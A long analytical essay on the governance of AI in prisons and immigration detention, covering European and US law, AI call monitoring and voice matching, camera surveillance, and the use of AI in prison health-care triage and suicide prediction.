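The Recommendation requires designated professionals, not automated systems, to make any decision that follows from a risk assessment, and services may use the results only to manage risk. The draft adds that staff should revise an assessment as the person changes, and should use it to plan support as well as to justify restrictions. This partly answers Eiger and colleagues' complaint that sentencing algorithms ignore whether help would lower the risk they estimate. These rules do less to stop an officer from approving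 every score without thinking, because that officer is still a professional making a decision.

When a decision based on AI affects someone's human rights, that person should have a human review and an effective way to complain. The drafters intend this to cover AI that only assists a decision, so a prison could not avoid these requirements by arguing that staff made the final decision. They also want people to learn what part AI played in decisions about them, but they allow exceptions on "competing legitimate overriding grounds". Prisons would often cite security as such a ground.

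The Recommendation protects human contact more firmly than any of the American federal rules. AI may help plan a prisoner's rehabilitation, arrange a lawyer's visit or support remote diagnosis, but it should not replace regular face-to-face meetings, because relationships with staff help people stop offending. The draft goes further and says a staff shortage is not a sufficient reason to replace people with machines, although shortages are the main reason prisons buy surveillance products.

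Independent evaluators should regularly check each system's performance and unintended results, and the initial budget should cover the cost. OMB's rules, by contrast, allow an in-house reviewer. The draft would also have services stop using a system if they cannot prevent the harm it does.

### What the Recommendation lacks

The Recommendation is not binding. Governments "should" follow it, but a prisoner cannot sue a prison for ignoring it. Wahl (2024), in *Council of Europe Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in Prisons and Probation*, contrasts it with the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a legally binding but much more general treaty.

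The Recommendation also gives prisoners no right to opt out. The commentary treats the imbalance of power between prisons and prisoners as too great for consent to serve, in principle, as the legal basis for processing personal data, though it allows for exceptions in individual cases. This is a defensible reason for not relying on consent, but the Recommendation could still have given some weight to a prisoner's refusal.

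Prisoners have little say over which AI systems a prison adopts. States should consult prison and probation services about what AI they need for security. Under the draft commentary, staff should also be "consulted and engaged", while people under their supervision "should be informed". Its general remarks about involving society do not give prisoners a specific role.

How the text was drafted may explain this. EuroPris, an association of European prison services, reports in its webinar announcement *The Implementation of the Council of Europe Recommendations* (2025) that three experts supported the working group that drafted it, two of whom worked for the Finnish and Swedish prison services. EuroPris also reports that panellists at the webinar acknowledged that the process was largely expert-driven and hoped for public comment after publication. People who run prisons know which rules are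 workable, but they also tend to be the ones who want the technology. Finland's service, for example, was already developing RISE AI, a system that recommends rehabilitation services to prisoners.

There is little evidence that states have applied the Recommendation. Latvia published an official translation in August 2025 (Valsts valodas centrs, *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5 of the Committee of Ministers to member States*, 2025), but this does not show that any prison changed its practice. The EuroPris panellists suggested that each service start by writing its own AI policy. A 2021 review cited in the draft commentary found that almost no European jurisdiction had a policy or law on AI in prisons and probation.

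### Which European Union bans reach prisons

The European Union's AI Act is binding and has banned some practices since 2 February 2025. National authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The table takes its list of the original eight bans from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) and applies their wording to prisons.

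| Banned practice | Reach in prisons |
|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive AI likely to cause significant harm | Applies |
| Harmful exploitation of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Applies, but imprisonment itself may not count as such a situation |
| Social scoring | Applies if a score leads to disproportionate treatment, or uses data from an unrelated part of life to treat someone worse |
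| Predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality | Seldom protects convicted prisoners or criminal suspects |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | Applies, including to suppliers |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Protects staff, but not prisoners in general |
| Using biometric data to infer race, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits | Applies, with an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
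| Live facial recognition by law enforcement in publicly accessible places | Does not apply inside prisons |

The ban on predicting crime seems like it should cover reoffending scores. Its stated reason is that people should be judged on what they have done, not on what an AI predicts from their characteristics. The Commission's examples of systems that probably break the ban include a police tool that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score.

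Yet the same reasoning does not protect most prisoners. In draft examples from May 2026, the European Commission treats a prison's reoffending tool as permitted, because a conviction, or detention on suspicion of a crime, is a verifiable fact that links the person to criminal activity. This distinction is weak inside a prison, because all convicted prisoners have a conviction and it cannot explain why one gets a higher score than another. The Commission's example tool may also use the rest of the criminal record, violence in prison and "socio-economic data". If two prisoners with the same record and conduct get different scores because one grew up poor, the tool is separating them by the kind of characteristic the ban was meant to exclude.

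Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, facts take a prediction outside the ban only if they are "real, substantial and meaningful". A court could hold that a conviction does not meet this standard if it barely affects the score. The ban may protect some immigration detainees better than it protects prisoners, because a person held for a visa violation may have no link to a crime. But the ban covers only predictions of criminal offences, so it would not stop a tool from estimating whether a detainee will miss a hearing.

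### Why emotion recognition remains legal in custody

The EU's AI Act bans employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites doubts about the science and the imbalance of power at work and in education. Neither reason explains why the ban covers only those two settings. Prisoners have less power over their guards than employees have over their managers, and the European Commission describes law enforcement uses of AI as involving "a significant degree of power imbalance".

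The limit reflects a political bargain more than a difference in principle. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban that also covered law enforcement and border management, but the final law left those areas out. This has an odd result in prisons, which are also workplaces. A prison would normally be breaking the law if it used a camera to infer whether its officers were angry, but it may use the same camera on prisoners. Prisoners might have a claim to protection only during lessons or shifts in the prison's classroom or workshop.

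European Union lawmakers reopened the list of banned AI uses through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but no bans aimed at custody.

### High-risk uses and the delayed timetable

The Act classes most of the prison AI it regulates as high-risk, which means institutions may use it if they and the supplier meet certain requirements. For example, the people who oversee such a system must have the training and authority to question its output and stop it.

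The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count prison services as law enforcement authorities when they carry out criminal penalties. The listed high-risk uses include reoffending scores, tools that support parole decisions and AI lie detectors. They also cover private companies acting on an authority's behalf, so a government cannot avoid the rules by outsourcing a prison. Adding a human decision-maker, the way American agencies most often avoid such rules, does not by itself remove the high-risk label.

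A supplier can also exempt a system from the high-risk category if it only prepares a case file or checks a form for missing entries and does not profile anyone. Classification can also depend on how the supplier describes the product. A camera that detects anger or aggression as an emotion is high-risk, but one that detects raised arms or a fighting stance apparently is not, because it classifies a movement. A supplier could sell nearly the same camera under either description. A ban on emotion recognition in custody would face the same problem unless it also covered software that infers hostility from posture.

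The Act separately lists uses in migration, such as assessing people who want to enter or stay, examining their applications and identifying them. Monitoring daily life inside a detention centre does not obviously fit any of these uses.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties will now apply to law enforcement systems, and so to prisons, from 2 December 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. They will apply to AI built into products with their own safety rules from 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply to prisons, European prisoners are protected by the bans, data protection law and whatever safeguards their own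 country provides.

### Stricter positions

The Vera Institute of Justice proposes a narrower purpose than the Council of Europe does. Its *Accountability Principles for Adopting Artificial Intelligence* list five principles for the criminal justice and immigration systems, the first of which is to "limit AI use to shrinking the footprint of mass incarceration". The others are clear objectives, rigorous human oversight, public safety priorities that communities define for themselves, and disclosure. Karen Tan, Vera's director of innovation and strategy, told Bryant that without proper audits and oversight "there are serious questions about whether it should be used at all".

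Vera's limit would exclude many uses of AI. It would allow software that searches records for prisoners who qualify for early release, but probably not call analysis, which usually leads to punishments and new investigations. The limit is poorly suited to health care, because a tool that detects sepsis in a prison infirmary does not reduce incarceration, yet few people would want to ban it for that reason. Vera could solve this by applying the limit only to AI that supports custody or punishment.

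Some of Vera's reasons also do not support a limit on purpose. Bryant describes how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams and jailed him overnight after facial recognition wrongly matched an old licence photo to footage of a robbery. She also cites racial bias in risk tools. These are arguments about error, and a vendor could answer them with a better product. The limit follows more naturally from Vera's view that the United States imprisons too many people. If that view is right, an accurate tool that helps to imprison more people does more harm than an inaccurate one that nobody trusts.

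Some campaigners, such as Stop Oxevision, want a particular product removed. This demand is easier to act on than a general principle because it is clear which cameras would have to come down, but it does not cover a competitor's cameras.

Prison abolitionists go furthest. They wanted to end imprisonment long before the current AI products existed, and their view implies opposing even tools that make prisons safer or cheaper, because such tools make prisons easier to defend. People who think some offenders must be locked up will reject the premise, but they may still accept the narrower point that officials have less reason to hold fewer people if the same staff can supervise twice as many.

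### Whether bans preserve worse human decisions

If a state bans risk scores, officers will still decide who is dangerous. They will rely on habit, sparse records and perhaps a dislike of the prisoner, and nobody will measure how often they are wrong. *Principles for the Use of AI in Criminal Justice* (2025), published by the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, lists "reducing human bias" among the possible benefits of AI. The Council of Europe's draft commentary similarly accepts that algorithms might at best overcome the biases in human judgement, but warns that they can also repeat them.

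In an invented example, officers wrongly send 80 of every 1,000 new prisoners to high security, and a score would wrongly send 50. Banning the score would leave 30 more people in every 1,000 wrongly held in harsher conditions. Supporters of a ban cannot dismiss this harm by pointing out that the score also makes mistakes.

They can reply that a prison should first have to prove the improvement, in a trial like the one suggested for Aida, where staff decide without the AI's output. That is a good reply, but it supports a ban that lasts only until the prison has that proof. For classification, where somebody has to make a prediction anyway, a permanent ban is hard to justify by accuracy alone.

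The objection is much weaker against bans on surveillance, because most of the watching would not happen without the software. No prison has enough officers to study every prisoner's face for signs of anger all day. The Council of Europe's drafters warned that AI could make monitoring so effective that it leads to "a state of control that is unwanted". Bans on emotion recognition and on constant AI surveillance of ordinary cells therefore harm prisoners less than a ban on scores might, though they could do some harm if a camera would have caught an assault or a suicide attempt. The exception for acute danger would save some of those people, but not a prisoner whose crisis nobody had noticed.

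Solitary confinement is the hardest case. People in the United States have discussed giving isolated prisoners a voice assistant, like Amazon's Alexa, as a companion. The draft commentary cites the criminologist Aleš Završnik's concern that such companions might ease some prisoners' distress but also help to legitimise solitary confinement. A prison could avoid providing human company by arguing that the companion is better than an empty cell. But a ban would leave people already in isolation with nobody to talk to. A better rule would allow the companion only where the law already sets a firm limit on time in solitary, so that a prison could not use it to justify a longer stay.

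## The case from security: monitoring without consent

A right to refuse AI can seem odd to people who run prisons. Their officers already listen to calls, open letters, search cells and watch corridors on camera without asking prisoners' permission. If prisoners cannot stop an officer from listening to a call, it is hard to see why they should be able to stop software from transcribing it.

Prisons also have a duty to protect the people they hold, who can't move away from a violent neighbour. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that officials violate the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment if they know a prisoner faces a substantial risk of serious harm and disregard it. If a warden had software that could detect a planned stabbing but left it off because the attacker had refused consent, the victim would have a fair complaint.

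A right to refuse could also defeat the purpose of monitoring, since people who plan assaults or smuggle drugs would be the first to use it. The right might not help other prisoners much either. Prisoners make calls with a personal identification number (PIN), and some of them trade, steal or extort other people's. John Hamm, who used to run Alabama's prisons, calls this one of the largest threats behind crime organised from custody, in an endorsement published by LeoTech, which sells software to detect it. If a prison exempted some accounts from monitoring, those accounts would become valuable and their owners would be pressured to hand them over. This is probably the best argument against letting individuals opt out, and it doesn't depend on how well the AI works.

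Monitoring can also expose misconduct by staff. In August 2026 the sheriff who runs the New Orleans jail signed a contract for AI call monitoring, partly to catch deputies who smuggle contraband, according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026).

The security argument is weaker when the only person at risk is the one who refuses. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, wants wearable devices that track prisoners' heart rate and body temperature. A prisoner who refuses to wear one does not expose anyone else to attack. The jail may still be blamed if that prisoner dies, but hospitals also have patients who refuse monitoring, and they manage without forcing it on them.

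### The assault figures

Michigan's corrections department gave rising violence as the reason for the new prisoner classification system it announced in October 2026. It cited national figures from the Safe Inside Project, which reported that assaults on prison staff rose by 77% between 2019 and 2024 and assaults between prisoners by 54%. WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* reprints the announcement.

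Safe Inside is a research effort on state prisons, chaired by John Wetzel, a former head of Pennsylvania's prison system. The Justice Department funded its report, published in February 2026. *State prisons grew deadlier and more violent amid guard shortage, review finds* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Daily Dispatch, points out that the report did not give the raw numbers of assaults. Without them, readers cannot tell whether a 77% rise means a few hundred more assaults or many thousands.

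CBS News reports that assaults on employees in Michigan's prisons rose about 19%, from 299 in 2024 to 355 in 2025, and that assaults on prisoners rose about 10%, from 481 to 527. The system holds some 32,000 people.

Assault counts are hard to interpret because prisons record some minor incidents and miss some serious ones. In New York, about 98% of recorded assaults on staff over three recent months caused no injury or a minor one, according to a Justice Policy Institute report listed in Prison Policy Initiative's *Conditions of confinement*. Violence against prisoners is probably undercounted. In *The Dark Figure of Prison Violence*, Butler, Frost and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that about a third of male prisoners and a quarter of female prisoners suffer physical violence, and they think even these estimates are probably too low.

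A real increase in danger still seems likely, because deaths also rose, and they are harder to overlook than assaults. Safe Inside found that the death rate rose 47% between 2019 and 2024 in the 12 state systems with adequate data. Its researchers thought understaffing probably contributed but said they could not prove it.

If understaffing is the cause, the figures support hiring officers or holding fewer prisoners at least as well as they support buying software. The Prison Society's *Safe Inside* (2026) itself mentions reducing the number of prisoners enough to close some facilities. A warden can't make that reduction, though, and may not be able to hire more officers. In Michigan, one prison job in six was vacant in 2025.

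### Why American courts defer to prison administrators

Three Supreme Court rulings give American prisons most of their legal latitude to monitor people. All three came long before AI monitoring, so applying them to it extends them to a practice the Court had not considered.

In *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), people held in a federal jail in Manhattan, most of them awaiting trial, challenged several practices, including a rule that they expose their body cavities for inspection after visits. Staff had caught only one person trying to smuggle something in on his body. The Supreme Court upheld the searches and suggested that the low number might show how well they deterred people. A prison could defend call monitoring in the same way, treating many uncovered plots as proof that monitoring is needed and few as proof that it works, so no result would count against it.

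*Hudson v. Palmer* (1984) began when an officer in a Virginia prison searched Russell Palmer's locker and cell. Palmer said the officer had destroyed his property simply to harass him. The Court held that prisoners have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their cells, so the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, does not protect them there. Palmer could sue over the lost property under state law, but he could not object to the search itself.

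*Turner v. Safley* (1987) supplied the general test. Missouri had restricted letters between prisoners at different prisons, and had required prisoners to get a superintendent's permission to marry. The Court said that a prison rule may limit constitutional rights if it is "reasonably related to legitimate penological interests", and it told judges to consider four things:

- whether the rule has a rational connection to a legitimate interest
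- whether prisoners have other ways to exercise the right
- what it would cost staff, other prisoners and the prison's resources to accommodate the right
- whether there is an easy alternative that would serve the prison just as well

The Court upheld the restriction on letters but struck down the marriage rule as an exaggerated response to security concerns. Ordinary call monitoring should pass this test. It has an obvious connection to preventing crime, prisoners can still talk to their families, and no prison has enough officers to listen to everything. A database that kept a prisoner's voice on file for decades after release would be harder to defend, and a court might compare it to the marriage rule.

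In these cases, a judge asks whether officials could reasonably have thought a measure would prevent harm, and the prison does not have to prove that it does. This is a sensible limit on judges who know little about running prisons, but it means a court can find a monitoring system lawful even if no one has checked whether it works.

### Where the legal case is weaker

County jails were early buyers of AI call monitoring. Many of the people they hold are awaiting trial, so under *Bell* the monitoring has to serve security and not punishment. Police normally need a court order to tap the phone of a defendant who is out on bail. If a defendant facing the same charge cannot afford bail, the jail can record every call home and investigators can search the transcripts. The need to keep order in the jail explains some of that difference, but not searches for evidence of the alleged crime, which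 would be just as useful if the defendant were at home.

Calls to lawyers are supposed to be private, and prisons generally exempt them from recording, but the exemption has failed on a large scale. In 2015 hackers took recordings from Securus, one of the main prison phone companies, and Eiger and colleagues report that more than 14,000 of them were calls between prisoners and lawyers. AI makes such failures more serious. A recording that nobody has time to play does limited damage, but once software has transcribed it, anyone with access can search it for a defendant's name. Even a few failures could make clients afraid to speak frankly.

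The people whom prisoners call have lost none of their rights. They usually hear a warning that the prison is recording the call, and courts have generally treated staying on the line as consent. If a mother objects to being recorded, her alternative is not to speak to her son in jail. In *Procunier v. Martinez* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down California's rules on censoring prisoners' mail partly because censorship also restricts the free speech of the people they write to. The decision concerned censorship rather than surveillance, and the Court later limited it to outgoing mail, but it suggests that a prison should have to justify what it does to people outside separately from what it does to prisoners. Eiger and colleagues think the consumer privacy laws of about twenty states might also help somewhat, though these laws cover only some companies and were not written with prisons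 in mind.

### How AI call monitoring works

In May 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons went ahead with the purchase it had been exploring in December 2025, giving LEO Technologies, a Texas company that trades as LeoTech, a five-year contract worth more than $106 million. Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract* lists gang activity, contraband and signs of suicide risk among the things the bureau wants to find. According to LeoTech's *Verus AI* and the company's other public material, its platform, Verus, works roughly as follows.

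1. The prison's phone provider records the call, and Verus automatically collects the recording. It works with several providers, including Securus.
2. Amazon's speech-recognition service turns the recording into text, and other software translates it if necessary. Any mistake at this stage carries over into the later ones.
3. Verus searches the text for keywords and for slang from a list that LEO maintains. A recommendation model suggests related terms and misspellings, and newer AI models look for suspicious meaning even when no keyword appears.
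4. The software maps who talks to whom. It can also pull in details about the person who received the call from CLEAR, a commercial records database.
5. Voice-matching software checks who is speaking. It reduces a sample of speech to a set of measurements and compares them with measurements from earlier calls.
6. An investigator sees the flagged calls in order of priority and decides what to do about them.

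The choice of keywords determines much of what an investigator sees. In earlier contracts, LEO placed its own investigators inside the agencies that hired it, and they entered the words, phrases and regional slang to look for, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US prisons and jails using AI to mass-monitor millions of inmate calls*. LEO's employees therefore helped decide what counted as suspicious.

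LEO emphasises that people make every decision. This protects against automatic punishment, provided the investigator plays the recording and doesn't just trust the transcript. It doesn't protect privacy, because the software has already transcribed and searched the call by then. Reviewing the flagged calls also can't reveal threats that the software missed.

LeoTech says on its web page *Solving the real challenges facing today's agencies* that under 3% of calls are ever reviewed. The page is unfinished, with dummy Latin text and a dollar sign before the number of hours of calls, so the 3% figure deserves little trust. But if it is even roughly right, a shortage of listeners used to protect most prisoners' conversations better than any rule did. Verus removes that protection, and none of the Supreme Court's three rulings considered what should replace it.

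### Voice matching and its two descriptions

In July 2026 LEO launched Verus Voice AI, which checks whether the speaker is the PIN's owner. Tim Anderson, a senior vice president at the company, said that prisoners can share PINs or be forced to give them up, "but a voice can't be". A gang leader can still make another prisoner place the call and read out a message, and the voice would match.

Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (2026) follows a company press release in which LEO promised that qualified staff would review each finding before anyone acted on it. *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026) compared the release with LEO's product page and found a much broader offer. LEO invited agencies on that page to "upload any voice sample and instantly search for matches across all conversations". Elsewhere on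 its site, LEO advertises identifying speakers across agencies and "even when they don't want to be identified".

The two descriptions describe different powers. A PIN check compares a prisoner's voice with the voice on file for one account, while a search can start with anyone's voice, including a relative's or a journalist's, and go through every recorded call. The descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, because a person could review the results of either.

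Searching calls for a voice also creates a different risk of error from checking PINs. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different voices once in every 10,000 comparisons (an invented rate). In a PIN check, a false match means the prison misses one borrowed PIN. In a search of a million calls, the same rate would produce about 100 false matches, each of which could put the wrong person under suspicion. A prison that bought the product to stop PIN abuse could use it only for PIN checks without weakening the security argument much.

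### What earlier investigations found

Suffolk County, New York, began piloting Verus in its jail in 2019. When the sheriff asked the federal government for $700,000 to pay for the system, his office called it a key tool against gangs and violent crime. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity that runs a news service, obtained county records showing that the jail was scanning up to 600,000 minutes of calls a month for a much wider range of subjects than gangs and violent crime. By then LEO had customers in seven states, according to The Star's *‘Scary and chilling’: AI surveillance takes US prisons by storm* (2021), a reprint of the investigation. The company now claims to serve more than 250 facilities.

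Some of the flagged calls had little to do with violence. Eiger and colleagues, drawing on the same reporting, describe calls that Verus flagged because they contained the Spanish word for lawyer or allegations that detention facilities were covering up Covid-19 outbreaks. A prisoner who tells a relative about an outbreak is doing something useful. A keyword search that finds such calls also lets officials identify who is complaining about them. The reporting doesn't establish that anyone in Suffolk punished callers for such complaints.

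Verus seems to have expanded from monitoring for crime to monitoring for illness, although Eiger and colleagues also write that it was originally meant to identify sick prisoners during the pandemic and only later spread to general surveillance. LEO began marketing the service to prisons and jails in 2017, according to ABC News, and Suffolk was using it before Covid-19 existed. This history still supports the researchers' main point that the system's uses spread once it was in place.

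More than 50 advocacy groups asked for an end to Verus in New York, partly because speech recognition makes more mistakes with Black speakers. Slang can be misread even when the transcript is correct. The Spanish word "mara", for example, can mean a gang or a group of friends.

### Cameras that look for fights and emergencies

Unlike call monitoring, AI cameras could help someone who collapses in a cell. In July 2026 Harris County, Texas, asked companies for information about cameras that could alert jail staff to medical emergencies and threats, but it has not committed to buying any. The county's jail has faced years of scrutiny over deaths and staffing, and only recently returned to compliance with state standards.

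Tracy Woodson-Smith, whose son Kevin Smith Jr. died in the jail in 2023, supports the use of AI-powered cameras. She told reporters that if he was having an asthma attack, a camera could have shown the guards that something was wrong, according to ABC News' *Texas county explores AI-powered cameras to monitor jail inmates, improve emergency response* (2026). Some families, as well as officials and vendors, want more surveillance.

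LEO also sells a camera product. Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior* describes how Verus Vision AI analyses video from a prison's existing cameras. It looks for fights, falls, crowds and people in places where they shouldn't be, including staff alone with prisoners, which may help prevent sexual abuse. It also identifies people by their faces and the way they walk. Prisons count prisoners five to 11 times a day, and LEO argues that automating the counts would free officers for work such as escorting people to medical appointments.

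The company also claims that the software can recognise facial expressions that precede an attack, and visible signs of suicidal thinking or severe depression. These claims need much stronger evidence than the others. An officer can check a fall alert by looking at the screen to see whether someone is on the floor. But an alert that a man looks as if he is about to attack may give the officer nothing to check, and if officers restrain him before he acts, nobody will know whether the alert was right.

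Even an accurate alarm helps only if someone responds to it. On the Essex ward where Elise Sebastian died, staff muted the camera's alerts, according to her family's lawyer. A jail that buys cameras because it has too few officers will also have too few to respond to the alerts. Before it signs a contract, it should be able to say who will go to the cell at three in the morning, and how quickly.

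### Evidence of prevented harm

Most accounts of harm that AI monitoring has prevented come from the companies that sell it. In one early case, a prisoner in Suffolk County allegedly threatened on the phone to kill a judge, a prosecutor and members of his own family. LEO, which sells the monitoring system Verus, gave ABC News a partial transcript, and county officials said they were still investigating. Police would want to know about a call like that. It is unclear whether the man would have carried out the threat, or whether an officer or the person on the other end would have reported it without Verus.

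On the same unfinished web page, LEO also counts more than 33,000 "notable incidents" among more than a billion calls, or about one for every 30,000 calls. The company doesn't explain there what makes an incident notable or how many were false alarms, so the count could include anything from a foiled murder to a borrowed PIN. The company's estimate that automated counting and monitoring could free 37.6 million staff hours a year is a projection, not a measured saving.

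An evaluation would compare prisons that use a system with similar prisons that don't. The NHS England review found that the evidence did not support surveillance technologies on psychiatric wards, which is a reason not to assume that more surveillance reduces harm. But wards differ from prisons, and a system that doesn't make patients safer might still detect smuggling in prisons.

The Bureau of Prisons is well placed to test whether Verus makes prisons safer. It told companies in 2025 that it wanted to improve monitoring across its 120 institutions, and it probably cannot introduce Verus at all of them at once. If it chose at random which prisons went first, it could compare assaults, overdoses and suicides there with those at prisons still waiting. It should also count wrongful disciplinary charges. The trial would not require giving prisoners a right to refuse, and it would add little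 delay, since some prisons would have to wait anyway.

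## The case from unmet need: AI in prison and detention health care

Some prisoners want AI that their prison doesn't offer. In *AI Nurses and Carceral Settings*, Jayel (2025), who blogs under a pseudonym from a Florida state prison, writes that fewer than 20 medical staff, including one doctor, look after almost 1,900 people there. A prisoner who falls ill files a form and should see a nurse within 72 hours. Jayel waited two weeks with a sinus infection and had mostly recovered by the time the nurse called. Jayel asks for a voluntary "AI nurse", a machine that would ask what hurts, check the patient's chart, dispense basic medicines such as ibuprofen and offer an appointment if the problem kept coming back.

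Jayel has little access to news about AI, but the argument doesn't depend on knowing the technology well. If patients already get poor care, a safeguard that delays a useful medical tool harms them, and they can't go to another clinic in the meantime. Carlson reports that the physician Lawrence Haber is urging researchers to explore AI in correctional health care, where it is not yet widely used.

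The argument works only if the tool is better than the care patients get now and nothing simpler would do the same job. Jayel's own post gives reason to doubt the second condition. Many of the requests that overload the clinic are for painkillers that dormitory officers are supposed to hand out, and Jayel suggests letting prisoners buy a large bottle for about $10.

### What the state owes a patient

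American prisoners have a constitutional right to medical care, which most people outside prison do not. The Supreme Court held in *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976) that "deliberate indifference to serious medical needs of prisoners" violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment (Haber, Boudin and Williams, *Criminal Justice Reform Is Health Care Reform*, 2023). Under *Farmer v. Brennan*, deliberate indifference means knowing of a serious risk and disregarding it, so carelessness is not enough. J. W. Gamble, who had hurt his back when a bale of cotton fell on him, lost his claim against the prison's medical director because staff had seen him 17 times. The Court thought failing to X-ray his back was malpractice at most.

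A prison therefore doesn't violate the Constitution just by failing to buy a helpful tool. But buying one could change its legal position, because officials who get a daily list from software of prisoners at risk of suicide will find it hard to say they didn't know. This reasoning extends the ruling to a technology the Court never considered, but it gives a cautious warden a reason to act on every name on the list, whether or not that helps the prisoner.

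People in civil custody and people awaiting trial rely on the constitutional guarantee of due process instead, because the state may not punish them at all. Since *Kingsley v. Hendrickson* (2015), a Supreme Court case about force used in a jail, several federal appeals courts have held that detainees need to show only that their medical care was objectively unreasonable. Other appeals courts still require proof that an official knew of the danger. For people confined because of a disability or mental illness, the test under *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982) is whether staff departed substantially from accepted professional judgement. If hospital staff only followed a score, the hospital might struggle to show that they had exercised professional judgement.

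Under the Nelson Mandela Rules, the United Nations' minimum standards for the treatment of prisoners, prisoners should get health care of the standard available outside, a principle known as equivalence of care. The rules are not binding, and their 2015 revision predates today's medical AI. The principle supports arguments both for and against using AI in prison health care. Once ordinary hospitals routinely use AI to check scans, prisoners have a claim to the same checks. But a prison that offers a chatbot instead of a psychologist is not providing equivalent care if people in the nearest town can see a psychologist.

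### Too few clinicians

In February 2026, Democratic members of Congress, including Raskin and McBath (2026), wrote to the director of the Federal Bureau of Prisons about a "pervasive shortage" of officers, health care workers and mental health specialists. They said low staffing had led to lockdowns, which further restrict medical care. The letter comes from the opposition party, but journalists have described the same problem. *Amid ‘Catastrophic’ Shortage, Psychologists Flee Federal Prisons in Droves* (Schwartzapfel, 2026) reports that psychologists in particular are leaving.

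Many state prison systems have provided too little care for decades. Courts have ordered more than half of the states to improve prison medical care, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Cut-rate care*. In June 2024 a federal judge held California in contempt for failing to provide enough mental health staff for about 34,000 prisoners with serious mental disorders, and fined the state about $112 million. A quarter of the authorised posts were vacant in the early 1990s, and the judge found that the vacancy rate had since risen, according to Law360's *Calif. Sanctioned $111M In 30-Year Prison Staffing Case*. A spokesperson for the governor called the finding "deeply flawed" and pointed to a nationwide shortage, according to KFF Health News.

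An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling, San Quentin News reports. By March 2026 a receiver, an official appointed by the court, was overseeing the system, according to the Coleman Receiver's *Receiver’s First Quarterly Report* (2026). In February 2026 a judge also ordered a receiver to take over all medical and mental health care in Arizona's prisons, according to CorrPearls (2026), a bulletin for prison doctors.

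California's history strengthens the case for AI in one respect. If a state can't fill its posts even under the threat of enormous fines, someone who is ill this year can't realistically expect a fully staffed clinic instead. But a state in that position would also be tempted to argue that a chatbot lets it hire fewer psychologists. Courts could prevent this by refusing to count software towards the staffing they order.

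### Sorting requests for care

Triage software reads a written request, picks out symptoms and estimates how urgent they are, so that chest pain goes ahead of a request for new glasses. A chatbot can also ask follow-up questions. In many American jails, custody officers often judge the urgency of requests themselves, so these tools would be an alternative to the officers' judgment.

The prison communications company ViaPath has laid some of the groundwork by launching a portal where prisoners send health requests from a tablet and software routes them automatically (ViaPath, 2024). Such routing can run on simple rules, without AI. It also creates a dated record of each request, which would help a prisoner prove that nobody answered.

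Sorting requests for care faster shortens waits only if sorting causes the delay. The New York City Board of Correction found that more than a third of requests in the city's jails in 2023 ended without anyone escorting the patient to the clinic. Among patients who did get there, fewer than half arrived within the required one business day. The jails' health service, NYC Health + Hospitals/Correctional Health Services, disputed the findings in a 2024 reply, arguing that the board had confused the jails' own process with a separate telephone line that patients use to reach health staff directly. But if escorts are even part of the problem, better triage will mostly just reorder the list of people waiting in their cells.

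### Predicting suicide and self-harm

Researchers have studied suicide prediction in custody more than the other uses. Most of the tools either add up a new arrival's answers to questions about matters such as past self-harm and current thoughts of suicide, or search health records for patterns that preceded suicide attempts in earlier patients. The tools that use health records can score a person who doesn't answer questions.

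Kheibari, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing a Machine Learning Algorithm to Two Jails’ Practice-As-Usual*, compared a model with the jails' usual questions for 3,823 people booked into two Midwestern jails over six months. After the jails had asked their questions, the researchers applied the model, which was developed for outpatient clinics, to five years of each person's records from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They then checked who attempted suicide.

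In *Predicting self-harm in prisoners*, Ryland, Gould and colleagues (2020) asked 542 men newly arrived at two prisons in England 11 yes-or-no questions and followed them for up to six months. Their screen did not use AI, so it is a useful baseline that AI would have to beat.

Texas began using a tool across its prisons in 2022. *Predicting to Prevent* (Moss, 2023), an article in the prison agency's staff magazine, explains that the tool combines prison and health records and sends each prison a daily report of people at risk.

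| Tool | People flagged | Flagged people who later harmed themselves | Share of cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven questions, English prisons | 130 of 542 | 6 (4.6%) | 6 of 17 people |
| Jails' own questions, Midwest | 1,136 of 3,823 | 2.8% within 90 days | About half |
| Health-record model, same jails | 704 of 3,823 | 5.1% within 90 days | About six in ten |
| Texas tool | 6.5–7% of prisoners | Not given | 50–55% of incidents |

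(The shares caught in the two jails follow from the other figures that Kheibari and colleagues give.)

In the Midwestern jails, the model did better than the questions: it correctly predicted slightly more suicide attempts while flagging 432 fewer people. But the attempts come from Medicaid records after release, so the study provides little evidence about who will attempt suicide in jail. It also did not test whether using the model would save lives. The project's protocol, Comartin (2025), included interviews about whether jails would find such a model feasible and acceptable.

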